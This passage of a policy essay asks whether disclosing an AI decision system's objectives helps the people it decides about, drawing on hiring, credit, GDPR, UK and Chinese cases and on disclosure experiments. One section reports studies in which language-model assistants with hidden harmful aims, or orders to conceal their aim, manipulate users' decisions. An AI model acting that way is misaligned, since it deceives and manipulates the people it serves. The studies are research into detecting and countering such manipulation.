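The published numbers also look better than they should. The audits report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But many applicants do not state their sex or race. If the tool also rejected 20 women who had not stated their sex, the true selection rate for women would be 40 out of 120, and the ratio would fall to 0.67. Gerchick and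 colleagues found that such missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8.

Employers may also be choosing which audits to publish. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. That can be rational, because a discrimination lawsuit based on a published ratio could cost much more than the maximum fine, which is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year.

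If a truthful statement of objectives would be embarrassing, an employer may likewise prefer to publish nothing and pay a small fine.

### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the hiring law mainly in response to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75 per cent of them never reached the department. The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

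Even the higher number covers only part of the law. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers with published audits. The comparison therefore measures how well the department read documents that companies had already posted, but not how many other companies should have posted something.

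The department answered that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. But according to Timko and Schmidt, whose consultancy sells audits to employers, it declined to research why it received so few complaints or to set up a way to find violations without relying on complaints. The Comptroller concluded that the department had the power to investigate on its own initiative but rarely used it, whereas Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave it no such power.

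A low number of complaints is weak evidence that organisations are following the notice rules. An applicant who never learns that a tool ranked her won't know to complain, and one who suspects it may complain to the wrong office.

Enforcement may now be getting stricter. Sam Levine, a former federal consumer-protection official, took over the department in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes his early focus on hidden fees, subscriptions and delivery workers' pay. By October he was calling for the city to enforce its existing laws against AI companies, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their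 automated hiring tools. All the counts above predate Levine's appointment, so it is too early to know whether more applicants are getting notices.

### Whether credit letters give the right reasons

American lenders have been sending refusal letters for half a century, and an applicant who doesn't receive one can sue. Missing notices are therefore a smaller problem in lending than under New York's hiring law, although bank examiners still regularly cite lenders for late notices and vague reasons. It is harder to determine whether the stated reasons are correct.

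In January 2025 the CFPB reported that its examiners had concluded that some lenders using complex scoring models had not done enough to make sure their notices complied with the law. The examiners directed those lenders to test and validate their methods of selecting the principal reasons given in the notices. Later that year the Massachusetts attorney general alleged that Earnest, a student lender that used AI in its lending decisions, had sent refused applicants inaccurate notices. Earnest denied wrongdoing and paid $2.5 million to settle that and other allegations. These cases suggest that some notices give wrong reasons, but not how often, because regulators choose which lenders to examine and seldom publish how many notices they checked.

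To pick the right reasons from a complex model, a lender needs software that works out which factors mattered. Blattner and Spiess (2023) tested such software with FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre, in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*. They applied products from seven technology companies, and several free tools, to a range of credit models. They judged the tools on fidelity (whether the factors a tool picks drive the model's output), consistency (whether different tools pick the same factors) and usability (whether the results help a lender obey the law).

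Nobody knows the correct explanation for a complex model's prediction, so testers have to check fidelity indirectly. One approach is to change the factors that the tool picked and run the model again. Suppose the tool picks card balances and time in job for an applicant with an 11 per cent predicted risk. If giving her typical values for those two factors cuts the risk to 6 per cent, while changing two randomly chosen factors cuts it only to 10.5 per cent, the tool has probably picked factors that matter to the prediction.

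FinRegLab (2023) concluded that some tools can reliably identify the important factors even in complex models. So a lender cannot fairly claim that giving accurate reasons is technically impossible, but it also cannot assume that whatever tool it buys will work.

The study tested the tools, not the notices lenders send. After a tool picks a reason such as "number of revolving accounts opened in the past six months", someone still has to put it into a sentence. If the lender instead uses the nearest item on an old checklist, the notice can be inaccurate even when the tool's result was accurate. None of these tools can recover the system's objective either.

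### Asking under the GDPR

European researchers can test whether organizations meet the duty to explain "the logic involved" by sending real requests. For a study published in 2022, Jacob Dexe and colleagues recruited insurance customers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden, who asked 26 insurers how they set premiums. The replies varied widely, and many had gaps.

Some of those gaps may have been lawful. An insurer could argue that a home-insurance premium does not affect anyone significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. The language of the request can also matter, because the Dutch text of the GDPR requires "useful" information where the English requires "meaningful" information. The extent of the duty was uncertain enough that Custers and Heijne (2022) devoted a separate study to it, *The right of access in automated decision-making*. The Court of Justice's 2025 ruling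 on Dun & Bradstreet has since made short replies harder to defend, so researchers who repeated the exercise now might get fuller answers.

A person who goes to court may still not get an explanation. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ordered Uber to explain to several drivers how its systems had helped to deactivate their accounts. The court thought that human involvement in some of the decisions was little more than symbolic. In October a lower court found that Uber had still not given two of the drivers enough information, and imposed a penalty of €584,000. Most people who are refused loans have no union to support them and can't spend years in litigation.

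Regulators have reported better results than the researchers. In 2024, 32 European data-protection authorities jointly checked how 1,185 organisations handle access requests of every kind, and about two-thirds of the authorities rated compliance as average to high. But they relied mainly on questionnaires in which organisations described their own procedures. An organisation that is excellent at sending people copies of their data may also never have explained a score. For 2026 the authorities chose to check the duty to inform people about data processing, including the logic involved, which should be more useful to anyone designing a statement of objectives.

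### Britain's register of public-sector algorithms

The British government publishes descriptions of the algorithms that public bodies use, in a standard format called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Organisations could take part voluntarily from 2021, and in February 2024 the government made the records compulsory for its own departments. The rule is a government policy, not a statute, and there is no penalty for breaking it.

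Nine months later the register held nine records. By then the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had listed at least 55 automated tools in the public sector. The *Guardian* then reported that no department had registered a tool since the rule became compulsory. Publication sped up, apparently because of the press attention, and by January 2025, two months later, the register held 33 records.

The records are better than one might expect from how few there are. The form has fields for why the organisation uses the tool, what task the model performs and what it produces. The Food Standards Agency's entry, for example, explains that its tool predicts the hygiene ratings of food businesses that inspectors have not yet visited, so that local councils can visit the riskiest first. The reader learns from this both the target variable and the deployer goal. A café owner who read the entry could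 object that a prediction based on her type of business and neighbourhood is a poor reason to inspect her café early.

She would have to know about the register first, because the council doesn't have to mention it when an inspector arrives. The form works as a template for a statement of objectives, but the register doesn't send the statement to anyone.

Registers of this sort also depend on officials to report their own tools. New York City keeps a similar list of the algorithms its agencies use. City & State (2026) reported in August that the state Comptroller had criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own algorithms. The city replied that its latest list contained a record number of tools, but the list could still be incomplete.

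### China's "purposes and intentions"

China has come closest to a trial of disclosing objectives. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Internet Information Service Algorithm Recommendation Management Regulations* (2022) cover systems that recommend content and products, rank search results, and assign work to drivers and delivery riders. Since March 2022, companies that run such systems have had to publish the systems' basic principles, "purposes and intentions" and main mechanisms. Companies that can influence public opinion must also file details with the regulator, which publishes a shorter version.

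The regulator released the first 30 filings in August 2022, including some from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. The public versions briefly described each system's purpose and, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), were usually a single page. Some reports made them sound more revealing than they were. Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants* reproduces one that described companies sharing "details of their prized algorithms". It is unclear how much more the regulator received.

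Modern Ghana's *Chinese tech giants submit top secret algorithms* summarises two of the entries. Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, recommends products "based on users' browsing and search history". Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, uses factors such as "how long a user engages with content".

Neither summary contains an objective. Taobao's would be true whether the system looked for products the shopper would be happy with or products with the highest commission. Douyin's is ambiguous about the role of viewing time. It could be an input, where the system uses what someone watched yesterday to guess what she likes, or it could be the target, where the system picks whatever will keep her watching longest. People worried about compulsive use would want to know which, but a company can meet a duty to describe its "main mechanisms" without telling them.

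Douyin published something more specific in 2025, after a government campaign against harmful recommendation practices. It explained that a video's priority depends on the probability of each action a viewer might take, multiplied by the value of that action:

priority = Σ *pₖ* × *wₖ*

Here *pₖ* is the predicted probability that the viewer will take action *k*, such as finishing the video or commenting on it, and *wₖ* is the value that Douyin assigns to that action. The formula discloses an objective, but without the weights a reader can't tell whether the platform favours videos people enjoy to the end or videos they argue about. Suppose a viewer has a 60 per cent chance of finishing video A and a 1 per cent chance of commenting on it, while for video B the chances are 30 and 5 per cent. If finishing is worth 1 and a comment is worth 2, A scores 0.62 and B scores 0.40, so A comes first.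 If a comment is worth 20 instead, A scores 0.80 and B scores 1.30, so B comes first.

The most useful Chinese disclosure came before the rules took effect. In 2020 a magazine investigation described delivery riders speeding and running red lights to meet deadlines set by an algorithm. The following year Meituan, the largest delivery company, explained that it calculates four estimates of the delivery time and gives the rider the longest. A rider can check this rule against her own deadlines and argue that all four estimates are too short.

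Meituan was answering a specific accusation, whereas the companies that filed with the registry were filling in a form. The penalties probably gave them little reason to do more, since the fine for failing to publish is at most 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. According to MLex (2025), the regulator said in May 2025 that its campaign had achieved some results but that problems remained. It mentioned problems with how well the systems worked and the quality of the content they recommended, but not with the quality of the disclosures.

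### Telling the causes of failure apart

An applicant who receives no notice, or an uninformative one, usually can't tell why. The employer may have decided that the law doesn't cover it, may be ignoring the law because nobody checks, or may not know what its own software predicts. Drafters and regulators need to know the reason, because heavier fines won't enable an employer to disclose what it doesn't know.

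That last problem is probably common in hiring. Wright and colleagues note that most employers rent their tools from suppliers, and that neither the employer nor its auditor can usually see the training data or the inner workings. They found 18 audit reports from employers, but only 13 different ones, because some employers had posted their supplier's report as their own. The city lets employers pool their data for an audit but expects each to publish its own results. When several deployers publish identical text, the most likely explanation is that the supplier wrote it and the deployers had nothing to add.

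Stock phrases are easy to detect by checking whether the sentence would still be true if the target variable changed. "We use scoring to make responsible lending decisions" would still be true if the target changed from late payment to profit, but "The score predicts whether you will fall 90 days behind within two years" would not.

| Cause | Sign | Rule that might help |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations decide for themselves whether the law covers them | Most publish nothing, and most of those that answer questions claim to be exempt | Every organisation above a certain size publishes either a notice or its reason for being exempt |
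| Weak enforcement | A second reviewer finds many more problems than the regulator did; test complaints go astray | The regulator checks a random sample each year, and affected people can sue |
| Stock phrases | The sentence would still be true if the system had a different target | The notice must give the predicted outcome and the period |
| The deployer does not know | Several deployers publish the same text or refer questions to the supplier | The developer must supply the target variable in writing before the deployer uses the system |
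| Nobody has tested the reasons | The lender cannot produce a test of its method on its own model | The lender keeps test results for the regulator |

The rule on exemptions should probably come first. Until organisations have to explain why they have not sent a notice, a regulator cannot work out what share of them is complying, and so cannot tell whether any of the other changes has worked.

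## Whether people understand notices and act on them

A notice helps a refused applicant only if she reads it, understands it, acts on it and gets a better result. Most studies measure just one of those steps. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, of whom 500 read the letter, 200 understand it, 20 appeal and five get a loan. If a clearer letter raised the number who understand it to 250, researchers would call it a success, but only about one more person would get a loan if appeals were as common and as successful as before.

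### What credit notices do for borrowers

The Federal Reserve and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote the rules for risk-based pricing notices, which go to borrowers who get worse terms because of their credit reports. In *Fair Credit Reporting Risk-Based Pricing Regulations* (2010), the agencies explain that the notices are mainly meant to get people to check those reports for mistakes. They also required the notices to warn borrowers that people with better credit histories may have received better terms, because they believed this could encourage such checks. Their belief is reasonable, but there is little published evidence about what people do with these notices or with refusal letters.

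Checking their credit reports would help some people who receive notices. In a 2012 FTC study of 1,001 consumers, about one in five had a mistake that a credit bureau corrected after they disputed it, and about one in twenty had mistakes serious enough to result in worse loan terms. But the researchers had helped these people go through their reports, and people who only receive a letter don't get that help from it.

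The best evidence that credit information changes behaviour comes from a field experiment on student loans. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, studied more than 400,000 borrowers from the lender Sallie Mae. Some received an email every three months saying they could see their credit score on the lender's website. According to Sallie Mae, they were 65 per cent more likely to look at it than borrowers who got no emails. They also made fewer late payments, and their scores rose. The average gains were small, but the emails were cheap, and the experiment measured both whether people looked at their scores and whether their payments and scores improved.

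In a survey, borrowers who received the emails were less likely to overestimate their credit scores, so the emails may have worked because some borrowers learned that their credit was worse than they thought. The emails may also have worked by reminding people to pay.

A refused applicant usually gets one letter, after the decision, whereas the borrowers in the experiment got repeated emails about loans they already had. She can improve her score but cannot change the lender's objective. The experiment therefore supports giving applicants personal information they can act on, such as their main reasons for refusal. It gives little reason to expect that a statement of objectives would change how applicants manage their money.

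People also act on numbers that they misunderstand. When Britain's Financial Conduct Authority tested how well people compare the cost of loans using the annual percentage rate (APR), many participants did not understand APR but still assumed that the loan with the lower rate would cost less in total. That is often wrong when the loans last for different periods. A $10,000 loan at 10 per cent costs about $1,600 in interest over three years, while the same loan at 9 per cent costs about $2,500 over five. Applicants could also misunderstand a cut-off in a refusal letter. An applicant who reads that her predicted risk was 11 per cent and the limit was 8 might conclude that she was close to approval, or that the lender thought she would probably default.

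### Spotting a mistake in an automated decision

The FCA has also tested explanations of automated credit decisions. *Credit where credit is due* (2025) describes an online experiment in which people judged whether a scoring algorithm had made a mistake. Some mistakes came from wrong data about the applicant, and others from flaws in the algorithm's logic. Different participants saw different kinds of explanation.

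The best kind of explanation depended on the type of mistake. According to the Australian trade body AFIA's summary, *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, a list of the data the algorithm used made wrong data harder to spot but helped people challenge flawed logic. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) notes that participants welcomed the extra information and felt more confident about disagreeing with the algorithm. A regulator that surveyed only their confidence would have missed that some participants had become worse at finding mistakes.

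Adding a statement of objectives to an existing notice might help a renter see that a landlord had used a score meant for loans, but it might also distract her from a false record of a missed payment. A test of the notice has to include both kinds of mistake.

Understanding a decision also doesn't guarantee that someone can challenge it. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives the example of an applicant who learns that the lender refused her because of a short credit history and high debts relative to her income. She may understand this and still have no evidence that the decision was wrong. The paper proposes letting people rerun the decision with different inputs, so they can gather evidence without seeing inside the model.

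Another 2026 paper, *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, points out that advice such as "pay down your card" assumes the lender was right about the applicant and that she needs to become more likely to repay. An applicant who contests the decision believes she would have repaid the loan. Studies of whether people know how to get approved next time therefore reveal little about whether they could win an appeal.

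### Fairness, trust and empty explanations

Many experiments instead measure whether an explanation makes a decision feel fair. A 2021 review, *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found mixed results. In one study, people saw an algorithm as less fair when explanations helped them understand that it had distributed something unevenly. Someone who wants unfair decisions challenged would consider those explanations successful.

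One of the experiments in the review came close to testing the disclosure of objectives. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), online workers learned whether an algorithm had passed or failed them. Some also received details of how its developers had built it, including the features it used, the optimisation process and its benchmark results. The review reports that the amount of detail made no significant difference to perceived fairness. Whether workers passed or failed mattered much more. Because those who received the details got them all together, the separate effect of the information about optimisation is unknown.

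Explanations can also win people over without informing them. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, someone asked to go ahead of people waiting to use a photocopier. For a small job, 60 per cent agreed when the person gave no reason, 94 per cent when the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93 per cent when the person said "because I have to make copies", which added no information. Malin Eiband and colleagues found a similar effect with software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), where empty explanations of an app's recommendations earned about as much trust as real ones.

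Refused applicants may be harder to satisfy with an empty reason. In the photocopying study, an empty reason worked no better than none when the job was larger, and most people care more about a loan than about a place in a queue. But a lender could still find that saying "we use scoring to make responsible lending decisions" reduces complaints, and conclude that its notice is a success. Regulators should not accept trust or a low number of complaints as evidence that a notice works.

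### Advisers who reveal a conflict of interest

For two decades, psychologists have run experiments on what happens when advisers reveal that they gain from giving bad advice. These experiments are relevant because the advisers disclose what they want rather than the facts behind their advice.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known experiment, which used jars of coins, and Cain's dissertation gives the details. Each of the 147 students was either an adviser, who could examine a jar closely, or an estimator, who saw it for about ten seconds from a metre away. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers earned more when the estimators guessed too high, and in one group a note in large bold type under the advice disclosed this.

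The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers with the conflict suggested $20.16 when the estimators did not know about it, and $24.16 when they did. Estimators who had read the note distrusted the advice somewhat more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their average error was $6.69, compared with $5.14 for estimators who did not know about the conflict, and they earned $1.25 a round instead of $1.59. The difference in pay fell just short of statistical significance.

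The researchers suggest two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may expect people to discount the advice and inflate it to compensate, or they may feel that a warning makes biased advice fair. The estimators' losses are harder to interpret. Most participants guessed too low even without a conflict, so distrusting inflated advice could make a guess worse. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), people with more information estimated house prices instead, and those who learned of the conflict again earned less.

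Sah repeated the house-price study in 2019. Advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosure, but Sah found little or no effect on how accurate the estimators were or how much they discounted the advice. When Sah combined these results with the original ones, estimators who received disclosures were still worse off financially. The effect on advisers is therefore better established than the effect on the people they advise.

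Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which people chose between two rolls of a die for prizes. One roll was worth more than twice as much as the other, but some advisers gained only if people picked the worse one. When those advisers recommended it, 52 per cent of people followed the advice if they did not know about the conflict of interest, and 81 per cent if the adviser had disclosed it. People who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to help the adviser. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) found that people also worry that refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when people could decide in private, had time to think, or learned about the conflict from someone other than the adviser.

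Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest reduced advisers' bias where people thought advisers should put clients first, and increased it where people expected advisers to look after themselves. A duty to publish an AI system's objectives might similarly restrain a hospital whose staff would be ashamed to rank patients by cost, but a lender in a market where everyone pursues profit could publish that aim and then feel free to pursue it harder.

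### AI assistants with undisclosed aims

Recent experiments have replaced the human adviser with a language model. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people an assistant to help with hypothetical decisions. In emotional dilemmas, 42.3 per cent of those whose assistant had a hidden harmful aim switched to a harmful option, compared with 12.8 per cent of those with a neutral assistant. People were about as likely to find the manipulative assistant helpful as the neutral one. Few of them would have worked out the aim without being told.

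*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) comes closest to testing the disclosure of objectives. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy, and the groups differed only in what they learned about the chatbot beforehand. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who learned nothing, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI. It rose by only 6.3 points among those who saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its aim.

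The AI label probably failed because people already knew that they were talking to a chatbot. At least 98 per cent of every group knew this, even without a label. If credit notices work the same way, telling applicants that a lender wants its money back will achieve little, but telling them that it is looking for profitable customers might achieve much more.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that their disclosure combined the aim with the method and the order to conceal it, so they cannot say which part mattered. The order to conceal may have caused much of the effect. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure looks most effective in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. A lender's statement that it wants to limit its losses does not alert readers to deception in this way.

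*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a less encouraging shopping experiment, in which people chose an e-book with the help of a chatbot that promoted certain titles. Without a warning, 61.2 per cent chose a promoted book. When the researchers warned people about the promotion and labelled the books "Sponsored", 55.5 per cent still did. The difference was not statistically significant, though the figures are compatible with anything from no effect to a drop of about 12 points. People may be so used to sponsored products that the label no longer bothers them, or they may not have minded which book they got.

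*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) went further by disclosing an assistant's aims and tactics during the conversation. Among 488 people, beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the assistant's harmful aim with these disclosures and 15.3 points without them. But the disclosures lowered people's opinion of the assistant's intentions more than their willingness to act on its advice. People disputed the content of the advice in 28.4 per cent of their messages and questioned the assistant's motives in only 4.6 per cent. If refused loan applicants behave the same way, many who know the lender's objective will still appeal only about their card balances.

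The same study shows why someone has to supply the objective. The researchers first tried to have a language model infer the assistant's tactics and aims from the conversation, but its answers rarely matched those of human readers, so they used the assistant's own record of its plans instead. A refused applicant sees only a letter, so she has even less to go on than the researchers did.

### Where the comparison with advice breaks down

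In all these experiments, the person who learned about the objective also made the final decision, so she could protect herself by ignoring the advice. A refused loan applicant can't do this, because the lender has already decided. Learning the objective helps her only if she can use it in an appeal or try another lender.

The experiments apply more directly to the deployer's own staff. A recruiter reading a language model's ranking of 300 applicants is receiving advice, as is a doctor reading a patient's risk score. Telling the doctor that the score predicts cost might make her rely on it less, as disclosing the chatbot's instructions did for Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants. It would be worth requiring deployers to show the statement of objectives to these employees as well as to affected people.

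Some of the psychological effects probably do not carry over. An applicant who reads a letter at home is unlikely to feel sorry for the lender or worry about insulting it. A patient might well feel that pressure if her own doctor explained that a company earns money from refusing her treatment. The experiments on private decisions suggest that she should get this information in writing, from someone other than her doctor, and have time to think before deciding whether to appeal.

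Knowing someone's aim also helps only people who have other information to rely on. Cain describes a study in which 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population after seeing a suggested answer. Warning them that the suggestion came from someone who wanted a high or low answer made no significant difference, perhaps because they knew few other relevant facts. People subject to a decision do know their own circumstances. A patient who learns that her score predicts the cost of her care, for example, can reply that her care has cost little because she could not get appointments.

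### The case against mandated disclosure

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that laws requiring disclosure to help people make decisions usually fail. Many people don't want to study a complicated decision, and many cannot follow the numbers or legal terms. A single disclosure is often too long to absorb. Even short ones pile up, because lawmakers add each notice without considering the others people receive. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think legislatures keep passing such laws because they cost the government little and offend few people. They also think these laws can take the place of rules that would protect people better.

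Much of this applies to statements of objectives. A legislature that could ban hospitals from using the cost of patients' care to estimate how ill they are might instead require hospitals to disclose the practice, and most patients would not notice what was wrong with it. A two-sentence statement would not overload a letter by itself, but a refusal letter may already contain reasons, a credit score, the name of a credit bureau and a description of several legal rights.

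In the student-loan experiment, a short, well-timed message changed what people did, which is evidence against the strongest version of the argument. Refused applicants also have more reason to read their letter than someone clicking through terms and conditions. Still, Ben-Shahar and Schneider are probably right that few applicants will study the letter closely.

Defenders of disclosure reply that it can work even if few recipients read it. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a 2007 book by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, *Full Disclosure*, for the finding that when public disclosure helps, it is more often because it changes the behaviour of those who must disclose. Journalists, advocates and regulators read disclosures that the public doesn't, and companies respond to these readers. Meituan explained its delivery deadlines after a magazine investigation, and British departments published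 more records of their algorithms after newspaper coverage.

Expert readers can ignore disclosures too. Maderer (2019) reports on a study of peer reviewers at a medical journal, whose ratings of papers did not change when they learned about the authors' conflicts of interest. Advocates who collect refusal letters may respond differently, because they are looking for objectionable aims, whereas a reviewer's main job is to judge the research.

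A more practical weakness of the reply is that journalists and advocates do not receive refusal letters. If a lender starts predicting profit, the evidence will be scattered across thousands of private letters. A legislature that expects outsiders to do most of the reading should therefore require deployers to file each version of their statement in a public register. Individual letters would still help by alerting the people with the best reason to complain. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who learned the chatbot's aim were more likely to support penalties for the campaign behind it, so some recipients may press for stricter rules even if they never appeal.

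### An experiment on the objective alone

No published experiment appears to have tested what happens when people refused by an AI system learn its objective and nothing else. It would not be hard to run. Participants could read the file of a renter whom a landlord has rejected because of a score, and then one of three letters. All three would give the same individual reasons, followed by one of these endings:

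- **Neutral:** "You can reach our office by telephone or email on weekdays. Please have your application number ready when you contact us."
- **Stock phrase:** "We use scoring to make fair and responsible decisions about our tenants. We review our methods regularly."
- **Statement of objectives:** "The score predicts whether someone will miss loan repayments within two years. We use it to avoid unpaid rent, and we reject anyone below 620."

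The neutral ending keeps the letters about the same length, and the stock phrase tests whether an empty explanation works just as well. Participants would then choose the renter's best ground for appeal from a list that includes "none".

Each participant would see one of three cases. In the first, the only fault is that the landlord uses a score built for loans. In the other two, the landlord uses a score that does predict unpaid rent, and the statement of objectives would describe that score. The file in the second case contains a missed payment that never happened, while the decision in the third is sound. More correct answers in the first case would show how many people can use the statement, though some improvement is inevitable because the other letters do not reveal the fault. The second case would show whether the statement distracts people from wrong data, and the third would show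 whether it encourages hopeless appeals.

Suppose the researchers want to detect a rise in correct answers from 40 to 50 per cent. The number of people they need for each letter in each case is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

where *p₁* is 0.4 and *p₂* is 0.5. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise of that size. The result is about 385 people. Three letters and three cases make nine groups, so the whole experiment would need about 3,465 participants, or somewhat more if the researchers correct for making several comparisons.

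That would measure only understanding. To find out whether applicants end up better off, a lender would have to add the statement to a random half of its real refusal letters and count successful appeals. Successful appeals are rarer, so the groups must be larger. Detecting a rise in successful appeals from 5 to 7 per cent of refused applicants would take about 2,200 people in each group. The lender should also follow the new loans for two years, because an applicant who wins her appeal and then defaults may be worse off than if her letter had not included the statement.

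## Whether disclosed objectives help people game the system

Many lenders would object to any statement of objectives because applicants who know what a system rewards will imitate it. Gaming a system means changing what it measures about oneself without changing what those measurements are meant to indicate. If enough applicants do this, the score no longer separates people who will repay from people who won't. The lender makes more bad loans and then raises its rates or its standards, which hurts honest borrowers. A disclosure rule meant to help applicants could therefore leave most of them worse off.

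The risk of gaming is a strong objection to publishing exactly how a lender calculates a score. It is a much weaker objection to publishing what the score predicts, because applicants can't learn how to look like reliable borrowers just from knowing that the lender wants people who repay.

### When gaming pays

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that wants to predict which pupils will do well. The number of books in a child's home is a good predictor, but parents who learn that the school counts books can fill an attic with unread ones.

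Hardt and colleagues treat this as a game with two moves. The institution publishes a rule, *f*, which gives 1 to people it accepts and −1 to people it refuses. Someone with characteristics *x* can then change them to *x′* at a cost of *c*(*x*, *x′*), and she picks the *x′* that makes

*f*(*x′*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*)

as large as possible. Going from refusal to acceptance is worth 2 on this scale, so she changes if the cheapest way of being accepted costs less than 2. In other words, people game a rule when the benefit exceeds the cost.

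Suppose an applicant's score is just below the cut-off, and the $10,000 loan is worth $500 more to her than her next-best way of getting the money. She could open a second credit card, which would make her balances smaller relative to her total credit limit. That would cost her $40 in fees and time and lift her past the cut-off, but it would not make her more likely to repay. She could instead work extra shifts and pay down her balances, which would make her a safer borrower but take effort equivalent to a $300 cost.

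If the lender publishes its factor weights, the applicant knows that either taking extra shifts to pay down debt or opening a second card will work. If it tells her only "we predict repayment within two years", she has to guess. Most people would expect a lender to prefer applicants with less debt, so say she gives the extra shifts a 90 per cent chance of working. A second card might seem as likely to hurt as to help, so say she gives it 20 per cent.

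| What the lender tells her | Expected gain from a second card | Expected gain from extra shifts | Her best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The factor weights | $500 − $40 = $460 | $500 − $300 = $200 | Second card |
| "We predict repayment within two years" | 0.2 × $500 − $40 = $60 | 0.9 × $500 − $300 = $150 | Extra shifts |

If she knows only the target, she does what the lender would want. She would prefer the card only if she thought it had more than a 38 per cent chance of working.

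The result also depends on how hard it is to improve. If working the extra shifts were as bad for her as losing $480, she would expect to be $30 worse off by working them, and she would try the card even at 20 per cent. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) analyses a similar choice between a manipulation that takes less effort but may fail and an improvement that takes more effort but will succeed. People improve when doing so is easy, but when it is hard enough, everyone who responds at all manipulates.

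Allowing repeat applications also makes gaming more attractive. If the applicant can reapply immediately, she can open the card first and work the shifts only if that fails, which raises her expected gain from $150 to $180. A lender worried about gaming might do better to limit repeat applications than to hide its target.

### Targets that people can produce themselves

A borrower who meets the target "repays within two years" has done what the lender wanted, but disclosing some other objectives does help people game the system. Some American hospitals, for example, looked for their sickest patients by predicting the cost of their care, which a doctor could influence directly. A doctor who knew this could order extra tests, and the higher spending might raise a patient's score even though she was no sicker.

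If a delivery platform predicts which riders will accept low pay, a rider who learns this can turn down a few badly paid jobs so that the app offers her higher pay. Most people would call this bargaining, although the platform would call it gaming the system.

The instructions an employer gives a language model are probably the easiest objective to exploit. If an applicant for the warehouse supervisor's job knew that the employer had told the model to prefer steady employment, they could describe three years at home as "freelance consulting" and would risk only being found out.

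A target is therefore risky to disclose when people can easily meet it without giving the deployer what it wants. Such a target is usually a poor stand-in for the deployer's goal, so affected people also have good reason to challenge it. The hospitals that predicted cost would have gained more by predicting illness than by hiding their target.

### The Kenyan phone experiment

The model assumes people know the rule and respond to it sensibly. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) points out that real people may spend effort on changes that lower their chances. A field experiment in Nairobi shows how often people do this when they know only the target.

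In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), 1,557 smartphone owners installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. The app imitated popular Kenyan apps that lend money based on such data. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app instead paid people according to what it predicted about them.

In the final stage, each participant might see an offer of up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, "if the Sensing app guesses that you are a high-income earner". Other offers rewarded people for seeming to have other traits, such as being intelligent or married. Some participants learned only the target and the reward. Others also saw the formula in plain language, such as 5 shillings more for every ten calls made and 1 shilling less for every ten texts sent, and could move sliders to see what they would earn. The researchers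 call the condition without the formula "opaque", but it hid only the formula and still disclosed the target.

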